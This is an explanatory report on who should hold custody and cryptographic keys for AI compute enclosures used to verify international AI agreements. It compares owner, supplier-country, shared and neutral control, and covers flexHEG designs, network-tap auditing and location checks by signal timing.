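# Who should control AI compute enclosures: location, custody and keys

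## What an AI compute enclosure is and what its keys control

An AI compute enclosure is a physical and digital boundary around the specialised chips that train and run AI models. Anyone who opens the hardware, alters it or moves data across the boundary either needs permission or leaves a trace, so outsiders can check certain facts about what the chips did without reading the work. The boundary may be a casing around one chip or the perimeter of a whole data centre. Somebody has to house, guard and repair the enclosure and sign its software updates. In some designs, somebody also decides whether the chips may run. Proposals differ on who should hold these powers.

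The designs are meant to let a state prove that it is keeping an agreement on AI training without revealing its secrets. Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train a model with more than a set amount of computation. Satellite images and electricity data can show that a large data centre exists, but very little about which calculations run inside it. A state that keeps the agreement could invite the other side's inspectors to read its code, training data and finished models, but these are also commercial secrets, and some may be military ones.

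*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) calls the party that wants to show its compliance the "Prover" and the party that checks it the "Verifier". Under many agreements, each state would be both. They face a transparency-security trade-off, because the openness that would demonstrate compliance also makes the Prover less secure. This trade-off has damaged arms control before. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack him. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective checks would have meant gathering trade secrets from civilian biotechnology firms.

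The trade-off is worse when the information is sensitive and when the check reveals more than the fact being checked. It is smaller if the Verifier's intelligence agencies already know most of what an inspection would reveal. A check that revealed only its verdict might avoid the trade-off entirely, and that is roughly what enclosure designers are trying to build.

### Attestation and tampering

The basic tool is attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it runs. The manufacturer puts a private cryptographic key inside the chip. At start-up, the hardware takes a digital fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level code that operates a device) and signs the fingerprint with that key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature remotely. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of controls for facilities that hold valuable AI models, says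 a remote party can verify such a proof without trusting the computer that contains the chip.

The scheme depends on the private key, the device's root of trust, because someone who copies it can sign false statements from another machine. To make this harder, the Verifier can send the chip a new challenge every few seconds that only the right key can answer. Harack and colleagues point out a weakness in this check, which is that AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops responding may just have failed.

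A thief with physical access can also bypass the software and attack the hardware. Designers respond with two kinds of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure makes interference impossible to hide, for instance with seals and cameras, though it may not keep anyone out. A tamper-responsive enclosure erases the device's secrets or disables the device when it detects interference. Its walls may contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone drills through it.

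*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) bases the choice between tamper evidence and tamper response on the purpose of the guarantee. Tamper evidence is enough if the Verifier only wants to know what the chips have done, because the Prover is worried about getting caught. Guaranteeing what the chips will do in the future requires a tamper response, because a Prover who has decided to break the agreement openly won't mind leaving evidence of tampering.

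The Verifier needs an enclosure because nobody knows how to inspect the chip itself without destroying it. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no non-destructive way to image them, nor of any way to prove that two chips are identical. An enclosure lets both sides treat the chip as untrusted and put simpler hardware, which they can inspect, at the points where data goes in and out.

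### Enclosures from one chip to a whole building

The smallest enclosure holds a single AI chip and its memory. The next size up holds a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of chips that work together on one task. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells a rack-sized machine with 72 chips. Harack and colleagues think the pod is a useful unit to govern because training steps and a large model's responses to users both run at about that scale. One gateway machine could monitor traffic in and out, and a few feet of empty space around the pod would make it harder to eavesdrop from neighbouring equipment.

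They also sketch a data centre in a shipping container, a speculative idea for militaries that would let their chips be monitored but would not disclose where the chips are. The largest enclosures are ordinary data centres. Inspectors compare the building with its plans, sensors detect tampering, and monitors cover the doors, much as they did under nuclear arms control agreements. Enclosures can also be nested, so a Prover trying to smuggle data out has to defeat the pod's gateway and then the building's.

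An enclosure's size affects how often someone needs to open it. A large enclosure needs less tailoring to a particular chip, so engineers can probably install it sooner. But the more chips it contains, the more likely it is that one will need attention, and each repair means opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen a sealed enclosure, and suggest including spare chips so that it keeps working after a few fail. This suits Nvidia's racks better than the grids in which Google arranges its own chips, where one failed chip complicates data routing. A large enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to probe and more chips if the attack succeeds. Reaching the logic inside a chip-sized enclosure would probably take something like a focused ion beam machine, but such an enclosure is also awkward to build, because its wall must keep probes out while letting through as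 much as 1,200 watts of heat.

### The flexHEG design

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study for the British research agency ARIA, sets out the most developed small-scale design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. An AI chip shares a tamper-protected casing with a much simpler guarantee processor, which sits between the chip and the outside world and can monitor its inputs and outputs. The guarantee processor counts the chip's operations and signs receipts for them. Processors can merge receipts from many devices into one signed statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing any device's count to the Verifier. When sensors detect a break-in, the device wipes its secret keys, and it may also blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. An owner can use the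 device only to prove claims about the chip's work, or the firmware can enforce rules, for example by blocking a training run that passes a limit. Signed updates change the rules, and the guarantee processor may stop the chip if no update arrives within, say, three months.

### Six powers behind the word "keys"

Discussions of who holds "the keys" to such hardware conflate four cryptographic keys and two powers that involve no cryptography. Different parties can hold each of these, and a party that holds one may be unable to act without another.

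| Power | What its holder can do | What the others must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity key | Sign attestations that others accept as coming from that device | That the key exists only inside the device, with no copy kept at the factory or extracted later |
| Update-signing key | Change what the device measures, reports and enforces | That updates hide no surveillance or loophole, and that they keep coming |
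| Licence-issuing key | Let chips run at full capacity for a set time, or stop them by issuing nothing | That the issuer neither withholds licences for outside reasons nor grants any in secret |
| Data-encryption keys | Read the models and results that leave the enclosure, or keep others from reading them | That the holder hands over its key once the checks are done, and that no unencrypted copy exists |
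| Entry and repair | Reach the hardware, replace parts, decide who else comes in | That a repair is only a repair |
| Wiping or destruction | Erase the secrets and models inside, or ruin the chips | That the holder does not act in bad faith or by mistake |

**The device identity key** should have no human holder, but in practice somebody installs it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports, for example, that Nvidia's H100 chip carries keys that the maker fuses in during manufacture. Whoever keeps the list that matches devices to public keys also has power, because they decide in effect which devices count as genuine. Manufacturers usually keep this list now. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production should publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare them.

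Trust in the key therefore depends first on how the device is manufactured. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose that inspectors from each bloc watch production and that testers closely examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slips *n* rigged devices into production and testers sample a fraction *p*, the chance that the sample includes at least one rigged device is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a sampling rate of one in a thousand, that chance is about 63% for a thousand rigged devices and 0.1% for one. Sampling is therefore a decent guard against hiding a large training run, which would take many compromised devices, but almost no guard against stealing a model, which may take only one.

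**The update-signing key** now usually belongs to the chipmaker, because a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's signature. Where firmware expires, a signer can stop the chips by refusing to sign the next version, just as someone else could by refusing a licence. The first version of the flexHEG idea would have curbed this power by building limits on future rules into the device. Petrie and colleagues judged that infeasible for early models because engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" in a formal language and then get a layer of unchangeable firmware right the first time, so the main remaining restraint is the choice of signers.

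**The licence-issuing key** controls operating licences, which are signed, time-limited permissions that a chip needs to run at full capacity. Petrie and colleagues regard expiring licences as the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner controls which signals reach the hardware and can block an order to stop, but cannot forge a permission to continue. They note that if a chip runs only after a trusted server nearby has answered its signal and so confirmed its location, the server's operator can also disable the chip by not answering. They propose limiting these powers with a baseline ruleset, a set of safe computations that a chip may always run, even without a licence.

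**Data-encryption keys** control who can read what leaves the enclosure. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme in which the hardware locks a newly trained model with two keys, one from the Prover and one from the Verifier, so neither can open it alone. After the checks, the Verifier releases its key, and the Prover gets its model back without the Verifier having seen it. Until then, the Verifier can deny its rival a model that may have been very expensive to train. If the two stop cooperating before the key is released, the Prover presumably has to train the model again.

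Custody is the physical possession of the hardware. It includes guarding the site and controlling **entry and repair**. One party may have custody of an enclosure in another's country, but that country, the host state, can still limit which people and equipment reach the site.

**Wiping or destruction** can be automatic or triggered by either side, and the political implications are quite different. In a flexHEG it is automatic, and the designers keep the mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A neutral data centre is under neutral institutional control, and both Prover and Verifier have inspected its hardware and monitor it. Harack and colleagues expect that each side might reserve the right to unilaterally erase or destroy every device there that has a memory.

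Some designs include only some of these powers. A flexHEG that only verifies, with no forced updates, needs no licence-issuing key, and Petrie and colleagues argue that this version would give states no new coercive power. Cryptography also lets parties share a key. Under a k-of-n rule, using the key takes any k of the n holders, so issuing a licence might require three signatures out of five. An Approver is a party whose signature is required to change the rules that enclosed chips enforce.

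### From monitoring training to governing chips

The idea is recent. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should periodically save snapshots of the model in training and record a cryptographic fingerprint of each. In Ansari's summary, inspectors would later examine the logs of a sample of chips, and the two sides would run the comparison on a neutral cluster that both trusted. This scheme would check how chips had already been used. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, extended the discussion to controlling whether a chip runs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published it in January 2024, and the flexHEG authors take the term "operating licence" from it.

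*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a memo from August 2024, set two conditions: there must be no technical way to bypass the checks without wrecking the device, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. The four layers it described were a secure processor, the inputs to that processor, tamper detection with self-disablement, and a power source that works offline. The hope was that checking on the device would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and even human inspections. The goal was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

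By April 2025, expectations were lower. Petrie and colleagues, whose report builds on the same original concept by David Dalrymple, concluded that early versions would need occasional physical inspections because nobody could justifiably trust new hardware to be flawless. Inspections require a register of who owns the devices and where they are. I can only read this change as making custody central to the problem again.

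### Products and designs in 2026

Several of the parts are on sale. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which combines attestation with encryption so that even the machine's operator cannot read the work. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne described Nvidia's version as an early release that covered a single server and that Nvidia did not claim could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. By then Nvidia was advertising that Blackwell could provide confidential computing across large clusters. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that the technology did not cover work spread over several chips, but his source was the 2025 flexHEG report, so his review is poor evidence of what the products can do now.

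Intel sells processors with features that a licence unlocks. Tamper-responsive casings also exist for small security processors. Petrie and Aarne counted four such devices, from IBM and Private Machines, with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, but it is unclear how well they would resist an attack by a state, and none of them has to cool an AI chip.

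The complete flexHEG is still a design. By April 2025 there was a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is much less than a sealed casing that can govern a training run. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for readiness and put flexHEGs and hardware off-switches among those that need further research and development. He rated physical inspection as deployable now, and described joint cryptographic approval of training runs by several parties as speculative, with no prototype. The neutral data centre is also a proposal.

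Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of serious work to displace other chips in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing machines, for instance by replacing the card that connects a server to its network, would be quicker, but the added hardware would probably be easier to defeat.

Location checks are closest to becoming law. The Chip Security Act, a bill that would require a way to verify where advanced AI chips are, was still before the United States Congress in November 2026. The Semiconductor Industry Association had called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking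 Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

### Four positions and three questions

Most proposals for allocating the six powers are close to one of four positions. The first leaves custody and keys with the owner, who proves compliance and can leave the agreement with its chips still working. The second gives the decisive keys to the supplier country and its chipmakers, who already make the hardware and sign its firmware. The third has rival states share the keys, so that no state can change the rules or stop the chips alone. The fourth places the hardware, or perhaps only the part that checks compliance, at a neutral site or with an international custodian.

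The positions differ on three questions. Can an enclosure protect the secrets inside it from whoever controls the building? What happens to the chips and models when a party leaves the agreement, seizes the site or comes under attack? Would a key holder use its power for purposes the other parties never accepted, and what could prevent that?

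## The case for leaving control with the owner

Under the first position, the owner keeps the building, the chips and the authority to run them. Outsiders receive evidence about what the chips did. If the evidence is bad or stops coming, they can't switch off the hardware and have to respond in some other way. The owner controls entry and repair, holds the data-encryption keys and issues any licences the design uses. It is harder to decide who should hold the update-signing key, and the designs handle it in different ways.

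One argument for leaving control with the owner is that outsiders then cannot abuse it. Harack and colleagues write that their main monitoring scheme "avoids the centralization of power" because the Prover keeps control of its own hardware and data. A state would also concede less, since it would have to let monitors in but would not have to hand over its computing capacity to anyone else. But few of the people who have worked out the details want the owner to hold every power. David Dalrymple, who came up with the flexHEG, would give an important one to governments.

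### What the owner has to be able to trust

In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divides the three standard aims of information security between a device's owner and the authority that sets the rules. Confidentiality means that nobody can read your data, integrity means that nobody can alter it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation. The owner should be able to trust the device on confidentiality and integrity. The authority should be able to trust the device on availability, so that the authority can block certain computations whatever the owner does, even if a foreign government is secretly helping the owner.

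His first criterion is that no authority can use the device to spy covertly on what it runs, "regardless of any future updates to its firmware". An owner can examine the current firmware but may have to accept later updates, so the hardware itself has to rule out the spying. A promise from whoever signs the updates would not be enough.

His second criterion suggests how it could. Every core function must work with no outside connection, or behind a data diode, a link that lets data in but physically cannot carry any out, so no update can leak data through it. A chip could even check its location using signed satellite signals that an antenna feeds in through the diode. But a device behind a diode cannot send attestations either. A strict diode therefore suits rules that a chip enforces on itself, but an agreement that relies on evidence needs at least a narrow outbound channel, which the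 owner must be able to check.

Dalrymple also gives the owner some protection against losing use of the device. The device may refuse work only under policies that the authority has disclosed, and there must be no secret way to shut down someone's operation. New policies might arrive every ten minutes, which would help in an emergency, but an update could also permanently exclude certain kinds of future policy. Petrie and colleagues later judged built-in limits on future policies infeasible for early devices. Until such limits are feasible, owners would have to rely on the diode, on public scrutiny of each update, or on the choice of signers.

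Nora Ammann and Dalrymple make the political case in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* (2025), an essay for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They argue that governments currently have to choose between no oversight and intrusive oversight. A developer who wants an outside evaluation, for example, may have to give the auditor the model itself. With a guarantee processor beside the AI chip, the hardware could attest on the spot that the model had passed, and no other information would leave the building. They compare this to the odometer, which let honest used-car sellers prove the mileage to suspicious buyers. They also want independent researchers to be able to check the whole design for backdoors. Because they doubt that chip companies would build the hardware in time, they propose a three-year public programme costing about $30 million.

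Enforcement is optional in the essay, but the same hardware could block unlicensed training of large models or enforce conditions of use on exported chips. Ammann and Dalrymple list both uses among the hardware's benefits, and they also want the firmware to be updatable when policy changes. An owner who buys a device that only produces evidence therefore needs to know who could later make it enforce rules.

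### Agreements that rely on evidence alone

Aarne and Petrie describe an agreement in which the hardware could only report, so nobody could use it to restrict the chips remotely. A group of states, ideally including every state that can make AI chips, would put flexHEGs on a large share of their data-centre chips and use them to show one another that they were following certain norms. The user would always know which claim the device was proving and could refuse a check, for instance if the demand was illegal.

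A state that refused without good reason, or broke the norms, would face retaliation by means other than the hardware. Aarne and Petrie expect that the other states would stop verifying and complying themselves. A government could block further chip sales to a company or a smaller country, or impose sanctions on it. Refusal might harm the owner, but only if other governments decided to punish it, whereas the issuer of an operating licence can stop the chips by not renewing it.

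Such checks could start without a treaty. A company releasing a model could attest to how much computation and data it used, which evaluations it ran and how the model scored. If flexHEG chips were scarce, the company could use them only to evaluate the finished model, which Aarne and Petrie think would provide much of the reassurance. A data centre with verifiable records of nearly all its work could also support the claim that no large unreported training run took place there. Outsiders could then check whether every publicly available model matched a reported run.

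The owner would still face considerable oversight. Retaliation requires knowing who is responsible, which is another reason to keep a register of devices. Inspectors would still visit a random selection of the registered devices. Devices might log when they were switched off, and the owner would have to explain the gaps. Tamper-resistant cameras could record the racks, provided the footage revealed nothing about the computations.

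Aarne and Petrie think a verification-only agreement would probably be more stable than one with binding rules, but they acknowledge serious limits. The actors most likely to misuse chips are the least likely to care about sanctions. A government could also let some chips "go missing" and plausibly deny taking them. One remedy they suggest is to deny the missing chips their operating licences. This would bring back the remote switch that a verification-only agreement is meant to avoid, so leaving control with the owner provides no good remedy of its own for missing chips.

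### Monitoring on the owner's premises

Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a system for chips that already exist. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The draft assumes that the Prover is a government colluding with all its companies to cheat, and that the Verifier is a rival government colluding with its own companies to steal secrets. Confidential data never leaves the owner's facility, even in encrypted form. The monitoring equipment should use parts already on sale, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than a hundredth.

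A power meter would be a less intrusive monitor, but it gives weak evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) models an owner who controls the chips' clocks, number formats and idle states, and who therefore controls how much work a given amount of electricity represents. The meter also cannot confirm that the work the owner declared ever ran. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each piece of work, because totals reveal little about whether a data centre is running a forbidden model or using a permitted one for a forbidden purpose.

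Suppose that a user sends a question to a model running on a monitored pod. The system would handle it as follows:

1. The question arrives over the pod's external network link, and the answer leaves the same way. A network tap, a simple device that copies passing traffic, reduces each group of data packets to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the data changes. The tap cannot distinguish the question from other traffic, and nobody can reprogram it.
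2. The hashes travel out along an optical fibre that splits in two, so the Prover and the Verifier receive and store the same stream. The Prover recalculates the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure the tap sent nothing else.
3. The Prover keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that states which hashes belong to which piece of work.
4. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its selection through a data diode into an isolated auditing environment on the Prover's site.
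5. The Prover supplies the matching data. Inside are at least two computers, one trusted by each side. Each checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, then repeats the computation to see whether it produces the recorded answer.
6. Each computer screens the work against the agreement, for example by checking that the model was on an approved list.
7. If the verdicts agree, both sides receive a minimal result, which may be no more than the hashes in question. If they disagree, nothing comes out and the two sides investigate.

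A Prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the check outright. A different answer from the repeated computation also leads to an investigation, because the Prover may have lied about the work or the equipment may be faulty.

The Verifier needs few checks. If one piece of work in a thousand breaks the rules, 3,000 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, and the number of checks needed barely depends on how much work the data centre does. This assumes that the Verifier recognises every violation it checks, and an unapproved model is easier to recognise than a suspicious use of an approved one.

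Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya sees almost no hope of finding a processor that two rival states would both accept. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. In Cankaya's system, both sides only need to inspect physical enclosures and optical components with no logic in them. A fibre splitter, for example, can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together.

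The Prover might still worry that the Verifier's tap was hiding a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses. The Prover's equipment therefore converts the light to an electrical signal and back, and sends the hashes on in batches or at random intervals. Another splitter returns a copy to the Verifier's device, which can confirm that the Prover changed nothing.

This design makes the update-signing key much less important. The taps have no rules to update. The complicated software is in the auditing environment, where simple hardware can check that both sides have signed a program before it runs. A bad update there could spoil an audit or be written to leak the audit's data, but it could not stop the owner's chips.

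A related proposal, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), puts the taps where a data centre's cables meet the outside world. Both designs exist mainly on paper, and Cankaya's has some large gaps. The draft leaves out secure installation and assumes that almost everything leaving a pod can be recalculated exactly from what went in, though it includes a question to engineers about how feasible that is.

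### A data centre that the Verifier cannot find

Some owners, such as militaries, could not accept inspectors on their premises at all. Harack and colleagues sketch a containerised data centre for them.

The arrangement begins at a shared facility that both sides have checked and secured. Engineers from each side examine the hardware together, because if either side took it away to test privately, the other could suspect tampering. They seal the machines in an ordinary shipping container, which is easy to move and hard to tell from any other. The Prover then takes the container wherever it likes and routes all the container's communications through the Prover's own network to hide where they come from. Chips, pods, network switches and monitoring equipment can each have a separate root of trust, so a thief would have to defeat several at once. The Verifier receives a nearly continuous stream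 of signed evidence from hardware it cannot locate. The Prover can cut the stream, but the Verifier would notice, and the agreement could require the Prover to bring in any container that stayed silent for more than a set number of seconds.

Harack and colleagues identify three problems. The first is that the evidence may reveal the location. A Verifier could set off an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, see when the container's sensors registered it, and repeat this from a few places to work out the container's position. Shielding, less precise sensors and deliberate blurring of event times would help. The Prover could also insist that the sensor data go only to privacy-preserving evaluations, and read their code carefully beforehand.

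Repairs are also awkward, because nobody may open the container outside the shared facility. A failed chip stays out of service until the Prover takes the whole container back for repair and reinspection. As with other sealed enclosures, the solution is spare capacity and software that tolerates failures.

The problem of scope is more political. A military may refuse to record every byte its computers handle so that the record can be checked at another facility, however private the check. It might accept aggregate figures, which could still reassure a rival somewhat. Or the two states could agree to use containers only for running finished models and to do major development in large data centres at known sites. That would protect the military's working systems, but the owner would have to give up secrecy for major development, which is probably the part of its computing that rivals fear most.

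Cankaya's draft and the container proposal disagree about what tamper detection can achieve. The owner has the container unsupervised throughout its working life, and the Verifier cannot send anyone to inspect it. Cankaya thinks full protection against tampering by a highly capable adversary is unlikely in the near future, if ever, and so requires cameras, sensors or guards around the hardware. Harack and colleagues reply that a state might steal one root of trust given enough time, but would find it much harder to break several without setting off an alarm. Cankaya's position is stronger for now, because separate roots of trust in the same container are of limited use if one technique for getting through the wall exposes them all.

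### Licences that the owner issues to itself

Operating licences can leave the owner in control, although they usually take power away from it. Harack and colleagues describe a version in which the Prover runs the licensing system for its own chips, and the Verifier monitors it closely enough to see every licence issued. The Verifier cannot refuse a licence, but it gets, in effect, a reliable running account of how much hardware the Prover has switched on.

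The Verifier has to be sure that no licence leaves the system unseen, perhaps because the server sits inside a monitored digital perimeter, and that no chip can run secretly without a licence. The second condition may be harder to meet. Harack and colleagues note that simple locks on a pod or rack might be easy to get around by rearranging the equipment, while locks built into the chips could be much tougher but can't be used until new chips are available. The Prover might be allowed to hide the server's location to protect it from attack.

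A Prover that left the agreement would keep full use of its hardware. Harack and colleagues think that some states might want this for political reasons, but that it makes an agreement less able to survive a shock unless the parties add another form of enforcement.

### Nvidia's argument against kill switches

Industry states the position more bluntly. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the company's chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. Nvidia published the piece after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

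Reber argues mainly that a built-in kill switch would make chips less secure. Good practice layers several defences so that no single flaw can bring down a system, and a kill switch creates such a flaw. Hackers would look for it, and the chips are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as data centres. He cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way in for the government. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and the government's access undermined users' confidence. Reber rejects the comparison with software that finds or wipes a lost phone, because the user chooses and controls that software. He likens building in a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

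The Clipper Chip was a way to read people's messages, so it is better evidence for Dalrymple's rule against covert surveillance than for a ban on every means of stopping a chip. But the worry about a single point of failure applies even to openly disclosed licences, because anyone who stole the licence-issuing key, or destroyed the only server that used it, could affect many chips at once. A flexHEG that could only report would avoid most of Reber's objections, provided the owner had agreed to it.

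Nvidia has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers, and the user control it supports is limited. Reber defends diagnostics and patches that customers knowingly accept, but he does not offer customers the key that signs updates. An owner whose chips have no kill switch may still depend on Nvidia for firmware.

### If the owner obstructs the monitors

The main weakness of the position is that monitoring and inspection happen on the owner's property, usually in the owner's country. Cankaya's system only works if someone continuously watches who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, how the taps are wired and what happens around the perimeter. Inspectors also have to check random samples of the components, and may need to take a part to a laboratory at short notice. The owner can delay a visa, keep an inspector waiting at the gate, or report that a flood has damaged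 the cable carrying the hashes. The owner could also build a replica of the monitoring equipment and practise attacks on it in secret.

Cankaya's main reply is that a state inside an agreement wants to cheat without anyone noticing, since it could leave if it only wanted to break the rules. Cryptographers call such an opponent a covert adversary. It is deterred when the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty for getting caught is greater than the expected gain. If a violation has a one-in-ten chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than ten times the gain. Obstruction serves such a state poorly because it is visible. A Prover that disables a tap also has to forge hashes that pass later audits, or the Verifier will see that the hashes have stopped.

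The reply works well against ordinary cheating, but it requires a penalty large enough to matter and two sides who agree on what happened, and the equipment can supply neither. There may be no large enough penalty for a state that thinks a secret project could give it a decisive advantage over its rivals. The two sides may also disagree about what happened, because a hash that fails to match could mean cheating, a stray cosmic ray or a software bug. Deterrence weakens if the owner can blame every gap on a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if the Verifier treats every malfunction as cheating. Cankaya would test the system to learn its typical faults and have both sides agree in advance on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a finding of error or malice. The draft does not specify those steps, which seems to be the most important omission because an owner who wanted to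 obstruct the monitors would probably do it through small, deniable faults.

The parties can at least make an owner's excuses harder to believe. Harack and colleagues note that most tamper-evidence measures have no effect on the Prover's security, because a seal or a well-chosen sensor can show that someone opened a cabinet without showing what the chips computed. An owner who refuses such a sensor cannot plausibly say that it was protecting its secrets. After the first intensive checks, inspectors would also come less often, mainly for repairs, random visits and challenges, which leaves fewer routine occasions for disputes over access.

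Some evidence does not depend on the owner's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines inspections with satellite and aerial surveillance, which can find large data centres and reveal major differences between what a state has declared and what it has built. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. Surveillance from above cannot replace the taps and could miss smaller sites, but it makes it harder to move a large project to an undeclared site. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accepts that monitoring only reaches declared chips, but argues that these would include all the largest data centres under most plausible agreements, and that cheats with small secret sites would still want to use the declared chips.

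If the Verifier stops trusting the monitors altogether, only crude options remain. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that even suspicion of subversion could undermine mutual verification, and describes two fallbacks. States could give one another full visibility into the work on their chips, which would expose the secrets that the taps and hashes were meant to protect. Or they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. The owner would then keep the building and the hardware but lose the income and services the chips had provided.

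## The case for control by the supplier country and the chipmaker

The company that designs an advanced AI chip normally keeps the update-signing key after the sale, so buyers already share control of their chips with the designer. The United States is the supplier country for the leading AI chips because Nvidia and its main competitors are American, even though a Taiwanese company manufactures most of the chips. Supporters of the second position would have the US government use its export laws and the designers' keys to control where chips go after the sale, and perhaps whether they run.

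The key matters to a buyer state mostly because, without it, its engineers can't write their own firmware, remove a function they distrust or close a security hole. They also struggle to judge an update. Attestation shows them that the code has changed, but to know what the new code does, they need the source code and a way to match it to what the chip runs. A buyer that trusts Nvidia may still worry about what the US government could order Nvidia to sign.

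This falls short of remote control because the buyer normally decides when to install an update and can keep the chips off the public internet. The buyer has less choice if the old firmware expires, or if attackers find a flaw that only a signed update can fix.

A rival state that relies on the chips' reports worries instead that the designer could sign firmware that falsifies them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any check built into the chips. They want engineers to develop openly published and heavily vetted designs for secure boot and tamper-proofing. Where a checking mechanism could also be used to punish, they suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

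Key revocation is a more drastic remedy. A chip can store a list of the signing keys it accepts, and blowing a microscopic fuse can permanently remove a key from that list. The designer could revoke its own key before the chips enter service under an agreement, leaving only keys that the parties hold jointly. The buyer would then no longer depend on the designer's future intentions, but it would still have to trust that the designer built the hardware to obey the fuse and included no second, hidden key. The buyer would also wait longer for security patches, because the new signers would have to approve each one.

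### Smuggling, wider exports and no treaty

The practical case for supplier control is hard for the other positions to match. Export controls work mainly at the point of sale. Once a chip has reached an approved customer abroad, the exporting government relies on paperwork and investigators to find out whether someone has resold it. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a Washington think tank, supports the Chip Security Act because it would make it harder for China and other American adversaries to get the most advanced chips through such resales. If an exporter checked each chip's location every week, it would discover a missing shipment within days.

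Better checks might also let the United States sell more. The original bill for the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) stated that such mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls, with larger and faster shipments to international partners. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that American controls on more than a dozen countries restrict harmless uses along with the military ones they target, and that if the United States could verify how chips are used, it could relax the bans and its companies could earn more. A country that would otherwise get no chips might reasonably prefer chips with a tracker, though one that can already buy freely gains much less.

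The last advantage is speed. One legislature and a handful of companies could set the system up without negotiation between rivals or a new international body. American export law also covers re-exports, so it still applies if the first buyer sends the hardware on to another country.

But supplier controls would bind only the buyers. If the United States and China agreed to limit the size of training runs, American-held keys would give China no assurance about American data centres, and China would be the only party whose chips someone else could stop. The controls would also not cover chips that China designed itself. Supplier control is therefore primarily a tool of export policy, and it could support an agreement between rivals only if the supplier also accepted some check on its own hardware.

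### Location checks by timed signals

The mildest of the main mechanisms lets the supplier estimate where a chip is. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its device identity key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip took *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 150 × *t* km from the server.

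A landmark in Singapore could check the location of a chip in a data centre in the same city. A reply within 4 milliseconds would show that the chip is no more than 600 km away. Hainan, the nearest Chinese territory of any size, is about 2,000 km away, and a reply from there would need at least 13 milliseconds. The check would therefore show that the chip is not in China, but the chip could still be in the parts of Malaysia or Indonesia that lie within 600 km of the landmark. Several landmarks in different places would narrow the area.

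An owner can delay a reply to make the chip look further away but can't make it look nearer. Network congestion has the same effect, so the server would repeat the test and keep the fastest result. The time the chip takes to compute its signature is a bigger problem, because ten milliseconds of computing adds 1,500 km to the circle's radius. If the server subtracts a typical computing time, an owner who finds a way to sign faster can use the time saved to hide some of the chip's distance. Sites near a border are even harder to verify, because a chip 150 km from China would have to answer within a millisecond to prove it was outside the country.

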